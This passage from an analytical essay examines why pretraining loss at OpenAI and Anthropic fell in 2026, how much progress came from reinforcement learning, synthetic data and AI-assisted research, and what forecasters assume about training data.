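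Kaplan was arguing against OpenAI's proposal, but the losses are OpenAI's own, and Pachocki concedes the general point. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki's post lists advances outside pretraining among the proposal's difficulties. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reads the chart the same way, attributing OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

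Still, this natural experiment changed several things at once. The reasoning models had more RL, but they also wrote much longer answers, which can raise scores without further training. The loss also covers only OpenAI's code, so a base model could have improved at medicine or history without these figures showing it.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast reasoning models improve over time when their base models predict text equally well. Their ECI scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%), and the result was about the same whether Ivanov measured prediction on code, web pages or mixed text. So roughly half the progress in open-weight models came from outside pretraining. That half includes more than RL, since developers can also fine-tune a model on a stronger model's answers. Ivanov is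 unsure whether the estimate holds for the leading closed models.

These records are good evidence that developers could make models much better without improving text prediction, but much weaker evidence that they did so without human data. RL still needed tasks, environments and graders, and 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments. Neither company has published how many of its tasks people wrote.

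### Why the loss fell in 2026

The loss fell steeply, when it should have stayed level if useful text had run out. Two days after OpenAI released its figures, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The analysis plots each model's loss against its release date and fits two straight lines, one up to February 2026 and one after, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year on the first line and by 0.156 a year on the second, 7.1 times as fast. At the later rate, the loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the earlier rate.

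The exact ratio depends on how one fits the lines. Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

Part of the pattern could be a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Toby Ord suspects this and that OpenAI admits the amount of test code is small, though the blog doubts the explanation. It also notes that OpenAI changed the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer splits a file into 5% fewer tokens and the new model predicts the whole file as well as the old one did, the loss per token rises by about 5%, for instance from 0.91 to 0.96. If OpenAI did not correct for this, GPT-4o may have been a better predictor than its loss suggests. But the change cannot explain why the loss stayed level from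 GPT-4o to o3, and it could explain the fall in 2026 only if OpenAI had changed the tokenizer again.

The test code might also have become easier to predict for reasons unrelated to general ability. If OpenAI's models wrote some of it, newer models trained on similar output would predict it more easily. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the code.

Anthropic's losses are a useful comparison because they come from different data. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, it fell from 0.313 to 0.250, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.225 with the unreleased November model, or about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast. Pretraining was therefore still improving at both companies, but the sevenfold change looks specific to OpenAI.

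One reason may be that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research producing results at once. OpenAI could then apply that research, along with computing power it had been unable to use, in several training runs close together. gw does not claim certainty, but calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat".

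The earlier losses fit this account. The loss fell from about 0.99 to 0.91 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, more than it fell in the next three years. The flat period may therefore have been the unusual part of the record. A catch-up should also end once the backlog is used up, but there was no sign of that by November 2026, when OpenAI's unreleased model had already reached a loss of 0.732.

Another explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR studied this at Anthropic in October 2026. Its central estimate, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the change. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)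 states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

RL may also account for that doubling. In a much later entry in the 2024 thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024) points out that each company's ECI trend has sped up only once, by a factor of about two. OpenAI's sped up in 2024, when its first reasoning models appeared and AI agents were too weak to help much with research, and Anthropic's sped up in late 2025. The same cause could have produced Anthropic's speedup a year later. This is a good objection to using the ECI trend as evidence of AI-assisted research, but it does not explain the fall in pretraining loss, which RL does not affect.

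OpenAI's faster fall in loss did not bring an equally fast rise in ability. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's index shows a break in trend in early 2026. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer. Improving at this can raise scores with little change in loss, as with o1 and o3. On this account, OpenAI's progress came first mostly from longer reasoning and then more from pretraining, so ability could rise steadily even as the source of the gains changed.

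### How much text these models needed

A catch-up and AI-assisted research could both work by getting more out of the text developers already have, so neither requires new human text. Anthropic's use of computing is consistent with this. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, revealed that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and many with far fewer. Kaplan explains that better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs have.

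A budget of 10²⁶ operations calls for about 18 trillion tokens at the efficient ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, or about 41 trillion with five times as much text per parameter. Both are far below Epoch AI's figure of 300 trillion. The forecast that text would run out assumed that datasets would grow along with computing budgets, and these models show that a developer can stay at the front of the field without such growth. Anthropic has not published its dataset sizes, so these token counts are only estimates.

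Neither company has disclosed how much of its pretraining text was generated by models, which is the most important missing figure. Anthropic evidently generates some, because Kaplan lists synthetic data, along with experiments and RL, among the things that still need a great deal of compute. A developer could add an RL-trained agent's successful attempts at coding tasks to the next base model's pretraining text. The new base model would then predict code better, and part of the gain from RL would appear as an improvement in pretraining. OpenAI's test set would be especially sensitive to this because it consists of code.

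The interpretation of the fall in loss therefore depends on how much of the new text models generated. If most of it was human, pretraining still depends on people, and developers have become better at using what people wrote. If models generated much of it, self-generated data is already replacing human text in pretraining too. Developers could help settle this by publishing the share of generated text for each model. Raschka would also like the losses plotted against training compute instead of release dates, which would show how much of the fall came from OpenAI using more compute.

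### Which abilities sped up

Loss cannot show how widely the gains from RL spread. A study of four capability measures gives some evidence on that. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up since 2023 on each of them:

- the ECI;
- METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time;
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks;
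- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

To put different mathematics tests on one scale, Epoch AI estimated an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *b* for each question. The probability of a correct answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *a* describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model has an even chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. The index can therefore span several years of models even if the early ones fail every hard question and the late ones pass every easy one.

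Epoch AI then fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a single straight line to curves that shoot up towards infinity. A flexible curve can almost always match past data, so the researchers judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024, compared its predictions with the following six months of data, then added the next observation and repeated the test.

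A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models, was the best predictor on the first three measures. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the study is better evidence that progress sped up than of how fast progress is now.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fit its results best. Epoch AI suggests that the test's conditions may explain this. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and recent RL has not focused on that setting. The three measures that sped up depend heavily on programming and mathematics, which companies have deliberately targeted and software can easily grade.

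The result suggests that the extra speed from RL transfers less well than the headline measures imply. WeirdML is itself a programming test, so the benefit may disappear when working conditions change, even within a field the model has practised. That would fit R1-Zero, which improved greatly on contest problems but very little on real software bugs. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a change in its trend.

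Models kept improving on WeirdML at their earlier pace during a period when OpenAI's base models had nearly stopped improving. Some of that improvement may have been transfer from RL, though better base models from other companies could also explain it. A test of office work or scientific judgement would be more informative than another coding benchmark, and Epoch AI says it wants to add measures from other fields.

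### What forecasters assume about data

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks an avalanche of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. From 0.732 in November 2026, the loss would fall to 0.70 in about two and a half months at the recent rate, or about a year and a half at the earlier rate. The forecast depends on developers continuing to find better ways to learn from the text they have or can generate. There must be a limit to how low the loss can go, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki counts not knowing this limit among the difficulties with using loss.

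Mowshowitz, extrapolating from METR's report on Anthropic, thinks AI research could be less than a year from fully improving itself, partly because METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. This assumes that whatever data Anthropic uses now will remain available as its models improve, and the redactions prevent outsiders from testing that.

An older LessWrong discussion, *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, suggests that METR's time horizon rose faster because spending on RL was rapidly catching up with spending on pretraining. On this argument, growth will slow once the two are about equal, and the total effect of the catch-up is to bring the longer-term trend forward by less than a year. Growth in the ECI had not slowed by late 2026, but the argument may still be right about RL, since better pretraining could have sped up progress just as the boost from RL faded.

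Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, if not more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel's forecast changed largely because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

The first half of that forecast needs AI research to provide feedback somewhat as mathematics does. Pretraining loss partly meets this need because it is a score that can be computed automatically. An agent can change a training method, run a small experiment and see whether the loss falls, without anyone grading the result. This feedback needs no new human data, but it uses computing power and can mislead, because an improvement in a small model may disappear in a large one. The second half of the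 forecast assumes much more, because law and management have no such score. For it to hold, either fields outside AI research must supply usable feedback or AI researchers must find methods that need far less of it.

Ege Erdil expects automation to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. The essay on cheap RL tasks that he co-wrote for Mechanize suggests a view of data that would lead to such dates. If computing power is of little use without carefully built tasks, and each occupation needs its own, automation can go no faster than people or models can build them. The forecast no doubt rests on other considerations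 too. Anyone who thinks models will soon build good tasks for most occupations has a reason to expect an earlier date.

Richard Sutton objects to synthetic data on the grounds that a strong agent soon outgrows any fixed way of generating it. His objection assumes that the generator does not improve. Self-play on software bugs gives the objection some support, since a fixed collection of bugs worked less well than a continuing supply. If OpenAI disclosed that generated text had caused much of the 2026 fall in loss, that would count against the objection only if the models writing the text had not been improving through practice.
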